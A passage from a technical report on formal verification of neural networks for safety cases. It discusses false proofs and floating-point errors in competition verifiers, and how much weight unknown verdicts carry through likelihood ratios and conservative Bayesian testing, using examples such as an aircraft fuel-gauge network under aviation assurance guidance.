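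In practice, the penalty for mistakes is weaker than the formula suggests. A tool's score on a benchmark can't go below zero, so once its points there are negative, further mistakes don't lower its score. More importantly, the organisers usually don't know the true answer, so a false proof loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If other tools do this for one false proof in ten, claiming a proof gains points on average at any confidence above 37.5%.

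The vision-transformer benchmark has little that could expose a false proof, because its proposers removed most of the problems for which an attack could find a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for the whole benchmark, but these later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and received full marks, while the next best tool managed 123. ACT may be right, but a safety case shouldn't rely on a proof that only one tool can find until someone has checked it in another way.

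### SoundnessBench and the size of a rounding error

The 2025 contest included 50 SoundnessBench problems, all with planted counterexamples. Every property was therefore false, and every reported proof was wrong.

| Tool | Counterexamples | False proofs | Points, no tolerance | Points, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
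| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

Kaulen and colleagues scored the contest twice because some counterexamples gave slightly different outputs on different hardware. An input could violate the property on the machine that found it but satisfy the property when replayed on another. Without a tolerance, the organisers gave points for the 30 false proofs. They also gave α,β-CROWN points for counterexamples to all 50 properties, so opposite answers about the same properties both earned points. With a tolerance of one millionth, all 30 false proofs counted as errors.

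The α,β-CROWN team also proposed this benchmark, which makes the tool's perfect score less impressive. The 2026 version is a better test because it mixes true and false properties. α,β-CROWN gave 14 proofs, 45 counterexamples and one wrong answer. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave 14 proofs, 39 counterexamples and no wrong answers, and left seven problems undecided. It scored 530 points to α,β-CROWN's 440. CORA, which had reported the 18 false proofs, made no errors this time, and NeuralSAT made eight.

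Two other results from 2025 show why it matters what "proved" means for each tool. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200 problems and came first when the organisers allowed no tolerance. With the small tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, possibly because NNV can use a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs on the text classifiers, but α,β-CROWN found that only 433 of the properties were true, so at least 362 of the proofs must have been false. SobolBox reports a proof when its search finds no violation, and its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". A safety case should group them with failed attacks.

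### Floating-point errors

Computers store most real numbers approximately, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. A GPU and an ordinary processor may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so they can compute different signs for a margin close to zero.

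Rounding can also make a verifier's own bounds wrong. If rounding errors push a lower bound from −0.000001 to 0.000001, the tool reports a proof that the correct bound doesn't support. The standard remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that errors can only make the bounds looser. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't make that claim for its GPU mode. Even with this rounding, a bound may apply only to the ideal network unless it also allows for rounding in the deployed one.

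For the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues fixed a reference program and version for replaying counterexamples. The input had to lie exactly inside the input set, and the tolerance rule from section 4 applied only to the output, with a limit of 0.0001. A safety team can adopt a similar procedure, with the deployed program and hardware as the reference. It can also use the verifier to try to prove a slightly stronger property, such as a margin of at least 0.001 instead of just a positive one. That leaves room for rounding error, provided somebody has shown that the error is smaller than 0.001.

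### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can provide evidence for a proof by saving enough of its reasoning for a separate and much simpler program to confirm.

For example, to check the proof in section 2 that splits the toy network's inputs at zero, the checker has to confirm that the two halves cover the input set, that the neurons treated as active or inactive really are, and that the algebra is right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split.

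Larger proofs follow the same pattern, with one entry for each piece and further entries for the neuron ranges. The proof for the sum of ten copies of $h$ in section 2 has 1,024 pieces. To produce a proof, the verifier mainly has to store the slopes and multipliers it has already found. Checking the proof takes roughly one bound calculation per piece, whereas the verifier may have needed dozens to optimise each bound. Exact arithmetic makes each of the checker's calculations slower, but it removes the rounding problem. The checker can take approximate slopes and multipliers from a GPU and recompute the bound exactly, because any slope between 0 and 1 and any non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound.

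A checked proof still applies only to the network file and the property that the checker reads. If someone wrote the property incorrectly, the checker can accept a proof of something other than what they intended. Zhou and colleagues also point out that proof production works only for particular verifiers, so it can't confirm the results of most other tools. The contest doesn't require proofs yet, although the organisers name this as a longer-term goal.

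Without a checkable proof, a team can still test the verifier. One test that takes little compute is to run the network on many sampled inputs and compare each neuron's value with the range the verifier calculated for it. A value that falls outside its range by more than rounding error reveals a bug. Another test is to run the same version of the verifier, with the same settings, on problems whose answers are known. One contest benchmark turns 100 logic formulas into networks, half with a counterexample and half without. In 2026, NeuralSAT answered all 100 correctly but gave 86 wrong answers on the text classifiers. The test problems should therefore use networks as similar as possible to the one in the safety case.

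## How much weight to give an unknown verdict

When a team has used up its budget, some properties will usually still be undecided, and some of those may be false. An unknown verdict can raise the probability that a property is false, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Which of these happens depends on the verifier, the attack and the network, so the team can't determine it from the verdict alone.

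### The likelihood ratio

Evidence counts against a property if it turns up more often when the property is false than when it is true. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{false})}{P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{true})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the property is false are multiplied by this number:

$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid \text{unknown})}{P(\text{true} \mid \text{unknown})} = \Lambda \cdot \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}.$$

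With a sound verifier, both parts of the ratio have a simple meaning. A false property can't get a proof, so it ends as unknown exactly when the search for counterexamples misses. A true property has no counterexample, so it ends as unknown exactly when the verifier fails to prove it. This gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{\text{share of false properties whose counterexamples the search misses}}{\text{share of true properties the verifier fails to prove}}.$$

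A failed attack therefore never counts against a property, and a failed proof never counts in its favour. An unknown verdict means that both the attack and the proof failed, and $\Lambda$ is the net effect of the two failures.

Suppose 2% of a team's properties are false, and its attack misses 10% of those. If the verifier fails to prove 20% of the true properties, $\Lambda$ is 0.5 and an undecided property has a 1% chance of being false. If the team switches to a verifier that fails on only 1% of the true properties, $\Lambda$ rises to 10 and the chance rises to 17%. The chance rises because the new verifier proves most of the true properties that used to be undecided and leaves the false ones undecided, not because any property has become less safe. If the team also improves its attack so that it misses only 1% of the false properties, $\Lambda$ falls to 1 and the chance falls to 2%, the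 same as the share of all properties that are false.

All this assumes that false proofs are rare. On the 50 false properties of SoundnessBench in the 2025 contest, NeuralSAT left eight undecided (16%) and falsely proved 12. If the false proofs count as misses, the search missed 40%, so the undecided rate alone makes it look more thorough than it was.

### An experiment with exact answers

Calculating $\Lambda$ requires knowing which of the undecided properties are false. Salman and colleagues' 2019 experiment makes this possible because its results list exact answers next to the bounds from relaxations. Their tools are old, and current ones would settle many more cases. The shares and ratios below are calculated from their published percentages.

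The experiment used small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The property to verify for each test image was that changing each pixel by up to a given radius can't make the network give a wrong answer. PGD gave a lower bound on the share of images for which the property is false. Each relaxation gave an upper bound by counting every image for which it couldn't prove the property. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit tried to find the true share.

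One relaxation was a fast greedy method that uses linear bounds with preset slopes. The other solved linear programs for every neuron to reach the best bound that the single-neuron barrier from section 2 allows. That took a lot of computing, and the experiments together used more than 22 years of processor time.

The exact solver finished on the networks that the team had trained to be easy to verify. At a radius of 0.2, it showed that 36.33% of the images had counterexamples. PGD found counterexamples for 33.85%, so it missed 248 images per 10,000. The greedy method's upper bound was 41.67%, which leaves 782 images per 10,000 undecided, and 32% of those have counterexamples. The best single-neuron bound was 37.50%, which leaves only 365 undecided, but 68% of those have counterexamples.

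| Radius | Undecided, greedy | False among them | Undecided, best single-neuron | False among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.93% | 22% | 3.85% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 7.82% | 32% | 3.65% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 9.56% | 27% | 2.88% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 6.04% | 22% | 1.77% | 75% |

Each row is a different network, because the team trained one for each radius. Within a row, both methods leave the same false properties undecided, because a tighter relaxation can only remove true ones from the undecided group. The tighter method therefore gives fewer unknown verdicts, but each is more likely to concern a false property. A team that upgrades its verifier but keeps its old attack should expect the same effect.

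At a radius of 0.2, PGD missed 6.8% of the false properties. The greedy method failed to prove 8.4% of the true ones, and the best single-neuron method failed to prove 1.8%. $\Lambda$ is therefore 0.81 when PGD is paired with the greedy method and 3.7 when it is paired with the best single-neuron method.

These ratios depend on which images are included. The published figures include images that the network misclassifies even when unperturbed, which make up 15.72% of the test set at this radius and can be found without an attack. When these are excluded, PGD missed 12% of the false properties, and the two ratios rise to 1.4 and 6.5. An unknown verdict from the greedy method then changes from weak evidence that a property is true to weak evidence that it is false. Yet the same 782 images are undecided and 32% of them are still false, because the lower base rate exactly offsets the higher ratio.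 A likelihood ratio is therefore usable only with the base rate for the same set of properties.

### The same method on other networks

The exact solver hit its time limit on the other networks, so it gives only a range for their true share. One of them had the same architecture as the networks above but was trained on images produced by PGD. At a radius of 0.1, PGD broke 15.86% of its images. The exact solver put the true share between 16.25% and 34.37%, and the best single-neuron bound was 61.59%. PGD and that bound together leave almost 46% of the images undecided, and the robustness claim is false for between about 1% and 40% of those.

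This puts $\Lambda$ between 0.04 and 1.3. It is 2.2 for the network trained to be easy to verify, at the same radius and with the same attack and relaxation. The difference comes from the denominator. The relaxation failed to prove only 3% of the easily verified network's true properties, but at least 41% of the other network's. Its failure to prove a property of the other network is therefore only weak evidence that the property is false.

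The results are even less informative for a normally trained network. At a radius of 0.05, PGD broke 53.37% of the images, and the relaxation showed that at most 97.95% could be broken. The exact solver could only narrow the true share to between 53.37% and 94.04%. Of the images that PGD did not break and the relaxation could not verify, anywhere from 0% to 91% could therefore be breakable.

For ten digit images per network, Salman and colleagues also measured the largest radius they could prove and the smallest at which PGD succeeded. The second radius was 1.5 to 5 times the first for networks with normal or PGD-based training, and less than 1.5 times the first for networks trained to be easy to verify. Every radius in between gives an unknown verdict. Suppose the proofs stop at 0.02 and the attack first succeeds at 0.06. The verdict is unknown at both 0.021 and 0.059, but 0.059 is only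 0.001 below a radius with a known violation. $\Lambda$ averages over such cases, so a team that has these two radii, or the bracket on the margin from section 4, should use them as well.

### Calibration from contest results

Contest results allow the same calculation for more recent tools. Kaulen and colleagues report two benchmarks from 2025 on which α,β-CROWN solved every problem, so its answers can serve as ground truth. The figures here use the scoring with a tolerance of one millionth.

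Of the 1,080 text-classifier properties, 647 (60%) were false. The tool nnenum proved 340 properties, found counterexamples to 636 and left 104 undecided. Subtracting nnenum's totals from α,β-CROWN's shows that 93 of the undecided properties were true and 11 were false. In a second benchmark, on networks that classify malware, 19 of the 150 properties (13%) were false. In that benchmark, nnenum left 13 of the 150 properties undecided, and seven of those 13 were false.

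| Tool | Undecided, text | False among them | $\Lambda$ | Undecided, malware | False among them | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 104 | 11 (11%) | 0.08 | 13 | 7 (54%) | 8.0 |
| PyRAT | 102 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 (9%) | 0.7 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | 2 (20%) | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 732 | 471 (64%) | 1.2 | 97 | 15 (15%) | 1.3 |

For nnenum, the ratio differs by a factor of about 100 between the two benchmarks. On the text classifiers, it missed under 2% of the false properties but failed to prove 21% of the true ones, so an unknown verdict made a property more likely to be true. On the malware classifiers, it missed 37% of the false properties and failed to prove 5% of the true ones, so an unknown verdict was evidence against the property. NNV left so many properties undecided on both benchmarks that its unknown verdicts barely changed the odds.

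Two other benchmarks were built so that the truth of each property is known. Of the 100 logic formulas from section 5, nnenum left 56 undecided. Fifteen of those were false, so $\Lambda$ is about 0.4. PyRAT left 41 undecided, and all of them were true. A high enough base rate of false properties outweighs any likelihood ratio. On SoundnessBench, for example, every property was false, so every unknown verdict was on a false property, whichever tool returned it.

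None of these numbers should be used directly in a safety case. For the text and malware benchmarks, the counts of true properties depend on α,β-CROWN's proofs being correct. Some of the counts are also very small. Even if the 13 undecided malware properties were a random sample, finding 7 of them false would be compatible with a false share anywhere from 25% to 81%.

The contest tables also count timeouts and crashes together with loose bounds. The time limit on the text classifiers was 20 seconds per property. A longer limit would probably settle some of the 104 and change the ratio for the rest.

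A ratio from the vision-transformer or CIFAR-100 benchmark also reflects how the instances were selected, as much as it reflects the tools. Because of the filtering described in section 5, another run of the same attack would find almost nothing on the vision-transformer benchmark, however many false properties remained. On CIFAR-100, the proposers kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the set.

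A better source is the team's own unknown verdicts. The team can take a random sample of them and give each far more computing time than the normal limit allows. Suppose it samples 40 and settles 30, finding the property true in 27 and false in three. The 10% false rate among the settled cases may not hold for the other ten, which are the hardest in the sample, so the data support only a range from 3 in 40 (8%) to 13 in 40 (33%).

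### From false properties to failures

The chance that a property is false differs from the chance that the system fails in use (section 1). Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, point out that the counterexamples that attacks find may be unrealistic or very rare in operation.

A team can bound the network's failure probability using the operational profile, which describes how likely different inputs are in use. Suppose the verifier proves the required properties for inputs that make up 92% of the profile and returns unknown for the other 8%. If failure means violating one of those properties, the network never fails on the proved inputs. Its failure probability is therefore at most 8%, even if it fails on every other input.

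Random tests can lower this bound a lot. Write $q$ for the failure probability within the unknown part, so that the overall failure probability is $0.08\,q$. To get it down to 0.1%, the team has to show that $q$ is at most 1.25%. If $q$ were any higher, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests there would be less than $0.9875^n$, which drops below 5% at

$$n = 239.$$

239 tests without a failure establish the 0.1% bound with 95% confidence. Without proofs, the condition is $0.999^n \le 0.05$, and the team needs 2,995 tests. For a target of one in a million, the team needs about 240,000 tests with the proofs and 3 million without them. For both targets, proofs over 92% of the profile reduce the number of tests by a factor of about 12.5 ($1/0.08$).

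The saving is smaller if the team can't sample the unknown part directly. Only 8 in 100 random inputs from the whole profile fall there, so collecting 239 takes about 3,000 draws. The extra draws are no problem if inputs are easy to draw but slow to test, for instance because each test needs a long simulation or a person to judge the output. The team can then discard the inputs that fall in the proved part without testing them.

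The 92% is usually an estimate. If it comes from 1,000 recorded inputs, of which 920 fell in the proved part, the unknown share could plausibly be almost 10%. To allow for that, the team has to show that $q$ is at most 1%, which takes 299 tests. The conclusion then rests on two statements, each with 95% confidence, so the combined confidence may be as low as 90%.

### Adversaries and changed profiles

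A low failure rate under the operational profile doesn't protect against an attacker, who can submit only inputs from the unknown part and needs just one that fails. If 1.25% of the inputs there fail, which the 239 tests don't rule out, an attacker who tries 300 random ones on a copy of the network has a 98% chance of finding a failure, and can then use it every time. Much rarer failures are just as dangerous if a search can find them. Random tests would almost never find counterexamples as well hidden as the ones Zhou and colleagues planted in SoundnessBench, and an attacker may have a better search method than the team does.

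The calculation can also fail without an adversary, because the profile may change. Suppose the system moves to a new region or season, and the unknown part grows from 8% to 40% of the inputs. The proofs still hold for the inputs they cover, so the bound from proofs alone rises to 40%. The test results would give 0.5%, but only if the inputs within the unknown part occur in the same proportions as before. If new kinds of input have become common there, the old tests may include none of them. Zhao and colleagues, whose safety framework appears in section 1, call changes to the profile a major challenge for every argument from field testing.

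### Conservative Bayesian inference

The confidence from the 239 tests means that a network with $q$ above 1.25% would pass them less than 5% of the time. This differs from the probability that this network is good enough, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. Bayesian inference can calculate that probability, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution over failure rates, which assessors rarely have the evidence to justify.

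Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues derive one of these beliefs from verification. They take the share of the profile that the proofs don't cover as a bound on the failure probability. They hold this belief only with confidence $\theta$, because the verifier may have a bug, or inputs close to a labelled example may not all have the same correct label.

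Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, set out the basic theorem. Suppose the required failure probability is at most $b$, and the assessor has prior confidence $\theta$ that it is no higher than some smaller number $\varepsilon$. The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, because a system that barely misses the requirement is the unacceptable one most likely to pass the tests. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the confidence in the requirement is at least

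$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}.$$

In the running example, the requirement for the unknown part is a $q$ of at most 1.25%. The number of tests depends on how confident the assessor already is that $q$ is at most 0.1%:

| Prior confidence that $q$ is at most 0.1% | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 80% | 135 |
| 50% | 255 |
| 20% | 375 |
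| 5% | 509 |

With no prior confidence, the formula gives zero for any number of tests. The proofs alone don't provide that confidence, because they show only that the overall failure probability is at most 8%, and the requirement is 0.1%. An assessor who knows only the 8% bound can't exclude a prior that puts all its weight just above 0.1%, and no amount of failure-free testing would shift that weight below 0.1%. The prior confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of similar networks or an audit of the team's own unknown verdicts.

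Doubt about the proofs needs separate treatment. If there is a 1% chance that a bug has invalidated them, the 95% may drop to 94%, and more testing in the unknown part can't remove that 1%. It makes sense to run some of the tests in the proved part, where a single failure would expose a mistake in the verifier, the encoding or the property.

### The price of caution

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much testing the worst-case prior adds. In one example, the assessor wants about 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the total probability this prior assigns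 to each of three ranges of failure probability: below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the worst-case prior that matches those three totals, the assessor needs to see 46,861 failure-free demands.

Most of the apparent evidence under the uniform prior therefore came from the prior's exact shape, which nobody had justified. One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320.

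After a failure, a team might want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Fixing a neural network may also involve retraining it, after which the old proofs no longer apply.

### When tests are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each test is an independent draw. Consecutive frames from one camera are not independent, so 239 frames from a single flight may provide little more evidence than one test. Salako and Zhao extended the theorem to cover an assessor who has some prior confidence that successes and failures come in runs.

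Failure-free tests raise confidence in the system's reliability at first, but after enough of them that confidence starts to fall. A very long run of successes could come from a reliable system, but it could also come from an unreliable one whose tests were all easy or whose output check misses failures. If even a reliable system should have failed occasionally by then, the second explanation becomes more likely.

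This doesn't happen if the system might be perfect, since a perfect system never fails. Confidence then rises towards a ceiling of

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-b)\,\varphi},$$

where $\theta$ is now the prior confidence that the failure probability is exactly zero and $\varphi$ is the prior confidence that the tests are positively correlated. With $\theta$ at 70%, $\varphi$ at 5% and a small $b$, the ceiling is about 93%. No number of tests would reach 95%, and the assessor would do better to look for evidence that the tests are varied and the output check works.

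Perfection is an odd assumption for a whole driving system, but it is reasonable for a single verification property, which may simply be true. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) writes the probability of failure on a demand as

$$P(\text{fails}) = P(\text{fails} \mid \text{faulty}) \cdot P(\text{faulty}).$$

For an undecided property, "faulty" means false, and a calibration like the ones above can supply the probability of that. If 32% of comparable unknown verdicts are on false properties, there is a 68% chance that the network will never violate this one. In case the property is false, the assessor still needs tests to estimate how often the network would violate it.

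### Unknown verdicts that share a cause

Suppose a safety case has 100 undecided properties, each with a 10% chance of being false. The expected number of false ones is 10, however the properties are related. But the chance that all 100 are true does depend on how they are related. It is about 0.003% if they are independent, and 90% if they are either all true or all false together.

Real cases lie in between, and there are good reasons to expect dependence. The properties often concern the same network, and neighbouring input boxes may contain parts of the same faulty region. If the network's gradients mislead PGD in one box, they may do so in others. When an audit finds a false property, the team should therefore raise its estimate of the probability that similar properties are false, especially nearby ones, rather than treat it as an isolated fault.

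A second tool also adds less evidence when it tends to fail on the same properties as the first. In Salman and colleagues' network at a radius of 0.2, the greedy method left 534 true properties undecided per 10,000 images. The tighter relaxation proved 417 of them, so when it failed as well, the odds that the property was false rose by a further factor of 4.6. A tool with the same bounds as the greedy method would have failed on all 534, so its failure would have added no evidence. Treating two similar tools as independent and multiplying their likelihood ratios counts the same evidence twice.

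### Counting every unknown as a failure

The simplest policy is to treat every undecided property as false. Researchers already do this when they report an upper bound on the share of images an attacker could make the network misclassify, and the 8% in the running example was calculated this way. The policy needs no prior, no calibration and no assumption about how the unknown verdicts depend on each other. It also gives developers a reason to resolve those verdicts, and they can't improve the result by running a weaker attack.

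The main objection is that the result can be very far from the truth and depends heavily on the verifier. For one of Salman and colleagues' networks with PGD-based training, at a radius of 0.05, the greedy method gives a failure share of 33% and the best single-neuron method gives 23%, while the true share is at most 11.4%. A manager who saw the first two numbers a year apart might think the network had improved, when only the verifier had changed.

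The policy also favours networks that are easy to verify, which is partly a good thing. At a radius of 0.1, it gives 17% for the network trained to be easy to verify and 62% for the one with PGD-based training. The first network is more robust, with a true share of 14.5% against at least 16.3%, though the gap may be far smaller than the policy suggests. But having few unknown verdicts is a poor goal by itself. The network trained for a radius of 0.4 had the fewest, under 2% with the best single-neuron bound, but it misclassified 68% of the unperturbed images.

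If an attacker can choose the inputs, it is hard to avoid counting unknown verdicts as failures, because neither calibration nor random testing limits what the attacker may find by searching. If the inputs come from a stable profile, counting unknown verdicts as failures gives a starting figure that tests can improve on. In the running example that figure is 8%. Lowering it to 0.1% depends on the profile, the independence of the tests and how their outputs are judged, none of which the verifier checks.

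## What the safety case may claim, and what to do next

Once a team has used up its verification budget, it has to decide what the safety case should say about the properties that are still undecided. Under a strict rule, an unknown verdict would not support a claim that the property holds. But if the team also ran an attack that finds most violations that exist, its failure to find any is arguably some evidence that there are none.

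### What a failed search supports

An Airbus case study is about as favourable to this reply as an experiment could be. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads, so that engineers can plan maintenance for each aircraft individually. The property is that changing each load by up to 5% never changes a predicted stress by more than 5%, or by more than 1 unit if the predicted stress is 10 or less. The team ran PGD on 1,000 test points, then CROWN on the points where PGD found no counterexample, then an exact solver on those CROWN could not verify.

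| Network | Violations found by PGD | Proofs by CROWN | Left undecided | Proved by the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 2 passes over the data | 442 | 554 | 4 | 4 |
| Trained for 500 passes | 448 | 529 | 23 | 23 |

PGD had found every violation. Anyone who assumed the property held at the 27 undecided points because PGD found no violation there would have been right in all 27 cases.

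Even so, 27 out of 27 is compatible with up to about 10% of such verdicts being false. The networks were also easy to attack, with violations at almost half of the test points. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that more stable networks may need stronger attacks, so PGD may not do as well on the improved version that a safety case would cover.

The strict rule is right about the claim "the property holds", because a single missed input makes it false. A well-calibrated attack supports a different claim, such as "at most 10% of the properties that survive this attack are false". That claim can be used, for example, as the prior confidence in the calculations of section 6. It can help support a requirement that failures stay below some rate, but not a requirement that something never happens.

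The evidence for the second sentence is the attack's record, so the safety case should cite that record instead of the unknown verdict. The verdict also means that the proof failed, and a failed proof is never evidence for a property (section 6).

### Unproved checks in conventional software

Engineers who verify ordinary programs have dealt with inconclusive results for much longer. One common method is abstract interpretation, which over-approximates what a program can do, much as a relaxation does for a network. According to a description from the École normale supérieure in Paris, the method is always sound but may be too imprecise to answer some questions. If the analysis can't rule out a division by zero, for example, it raises an alarm, which may be false. An engineer then has to find out whether the division by zero can really happen, and the unproved check counts as a possible fault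 until someone clears it.

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, and DO-333 is its supplement on formal methods. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes how a project can use both with SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. The developers write detailed requirements as contracts, which state precisely what each piece of code must do. They then analyse the contracts formally and claim credit for the analysis, which lets them do less testing. If the tools fail to prove a contract, the developers cannot claim that credit for it and would still have to run the tests that the proof was meant to replace.

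In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal method, including abstract interpretation, to a flight guidance system to show what evidence each could supply towards the verification objectives of DO-178C. The studies do not represent a complete certification effort. They also don't settle what to do about a neural network, because the system was conventional software.

The default also applies to networks, but the easiest way to clear an alarm, reading the code, usually doesn't work for them. In conventional software, an engineer can often clear a division-by-zero alarm by seeing that the divisor is a count that is always at least 1. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that a network's layers, neurons and weights don't represent design choices that anyone can trace back to a requirement. Reading them therefore usually won't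 explain why an unproved property should hold.

### Guidance for learned components

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a 2023 report by the European Union's aviation safety agency and the avionics company Collins Aerospace. They tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The methods could help show that the network was stable and robust and behaved as intended, but the summary lists the tools' scalability as a challenge. It gives no rule for a property that a tool leaves undecided. Neither does the announcement of results from MLEAP (EASA, 2024), a follow-up project on how to approve machine learning for aviation.

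NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as a product of the development process together with a checkable statement of fact that helps confirm that the system meets its requirements. Under this definition, a verifier's log is evidence for the properties it proved. For an undecided property, the log supports only the statement that a certain tool with certain settings did not finish a proof, which doesn't confirm that the network meets any requirement. The paper explicitly leaves open how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality, so it also leaves open how many undecided properties such a component may have.

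*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the AMLAS template for arguing that a network meets a safety requirement. The template has one branch for tests and another for formal verification, and a team can use either or both. When tests can't show whether the network meets a requirement, the AMLAS advice is to gather more test data. The formal branch rests on results that "prove that the formally specified properties hold", and the template has no guidance for a result that is neither a proof nor a counterexample.

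This omission lets a team with unknown verdicts drop the formal branch, rely on the tests and still follow the template. Someone reading the argument would not learn that the team had tried to prove the property and failed.

### An unknown verdict as a defeater

Assurance 2.0, the approach to safety cases introduced in section 1, closes this loophole by requiring a search for reasons to doubt each claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the developers of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby, don't reduce confidence to a single measurement but consider it from three perspectives: the positive case for the claim, the negative case against it, and the doubts that remain.

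In a hypothetical example, a network estimates the mass of fuel in an aircraft's tank from the fuel level at a sensor and the aircraft's pitch and roll. It must never overstate the mass by more than 50 kg, because a crew that believes it has more fuel than it does may fly too far.

The team follows a method for networks with few inputs from *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025). The team divides the input range into regions and tries to prove in each one that the network's error stays below the limit. Where a proof fails, it generates more data and divides the region further. When the budget runs out, the team has proofs for 960 regions and unknown verdicts for 40. The 40 regions cover steep turns with little fuel left and account for 8% of the expected readings. The largest overstatement found by an attack in these regions is 35 kg,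 and the verifier has shown that none there can exceed 80 kg.

The team wanted to claim that the network never overstates the fuel by more than 50 kg in its operating range. The defeater is that it might do so in one of the 40 regions. The team has neither a proof for all 40, which would answer the defeater, nor a counterexample, which would show that the claim is false. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0, a claim becomes "unsupported" if such a defeater remains after investigation. This label suits an unknown verdict because it doesn't imply that the claim is false. The 960 proofs are still valid, but they don't establish the claim for all 1,000 regions.

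Assurance 2.0 also uses counter-cases, which argue for the opposite of a claim, to reduce confirmation bias. Here a colleague might argue that the network's overstatement grows as the turn gets steeper, and that the attack's 35 kg came from the steepest turns it tried. If that is right, the team should search the steep turns again before deciding what to do.

### How the wording changes

The team can't keep the original claim, but it has several ways to change the claim or the system.

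| Choice | What the safety case would claim | What else the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | The network never overstates the fuel by more than 50 kg in the 960 listed regions. | The crew relies on the network only in those regions. |
| Weaken the property | The network never overstates the fuel by more than 80 kg in its operating range. | The fuel reserve covers an error of 80 kg. |
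| Add tests | With 95% confidence, the network overstates the fuel by more than 50 kg in at most 0.1% of readings. | This rate is acceptable, and the tests represent real use. |
| Add a runtime check | The gauge never overstates the fuel by more than 50 kg. | The check recognises the unproved regions, and the backup reading is good enough there. |
| Retrain | Version 2 of the network never overstates the fuel by more than 50 kg in its operating range. | Version 2 has a proof for every region and is accurate enough overall. |
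| Withhold approval | No claim about the network. | The existing gauge is acceptable. |

### Narrowing the claim

Narrowing the claim needs no further computing, since the proofs already exist. But the broader claim it supports may concern the whole flight. An aircraft sometimes has to turn steeply with little fuel left, so an operating rule prohibiting this could be dangerous. For the fuel gauge, the narrower claim is true but does not cover the 8%.

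Limiting the claim works better if the original claim covered more than the system needs. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a network that detects road signs in fog. A team measures how much fog makes the network fail its requirement. If that is more fog than the vehicle will meet in normal operation, the team can limit the claim to normal operation without losing anything it needs.

When a network has many inputs, the proofs may cover almost none of the input range. Ducoffe and colleagues proved stability in small boxes around test points, and a new flight with 216 loads will hardly ever fall inside one of them. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, raise this objection to all proofs of this type. They find it unclear what safety claim such proofs could support, since nobody can list every future input. That seems too harsh if the test points are a random sample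 of real use, because the proofs then support an estimate of how often the network is stable. The safety case should state this claim as a rate. The objection doesn't apply to the fuel gauge, whose 1,000 regions cover the whole input range.

### Weakening the property

If the verifier fails to prove that the fuel gauge overstates the fuel by less than 50 kg but finds an upper bound below 80 kg, the failed run has already proved the weaker 80 kg claim. That proof covers every input in the range and doesn't depend on how often the aircraft makes steep turns.

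Whether the 80 kg bound is useful depends on the aircraft. If the 50 kg limit came from the fuel reserve, somebody has to agree to carry another 30 kg of fuel. It would be a mistake to choose 80 kg because the verifier could prove it and only then look for reasons why it is safe. A bound can also be too loose to be useful. If the verifier had shown only that the overstatement stays below 4,000 kg, no airline would accept the reserve needed to cover it.

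Further verification can still help even if it never proves the 50 kg limit. Lowering the bound from 80 kg to 60 kg would save 20 kg of reserve on every flight.

### Adding tests

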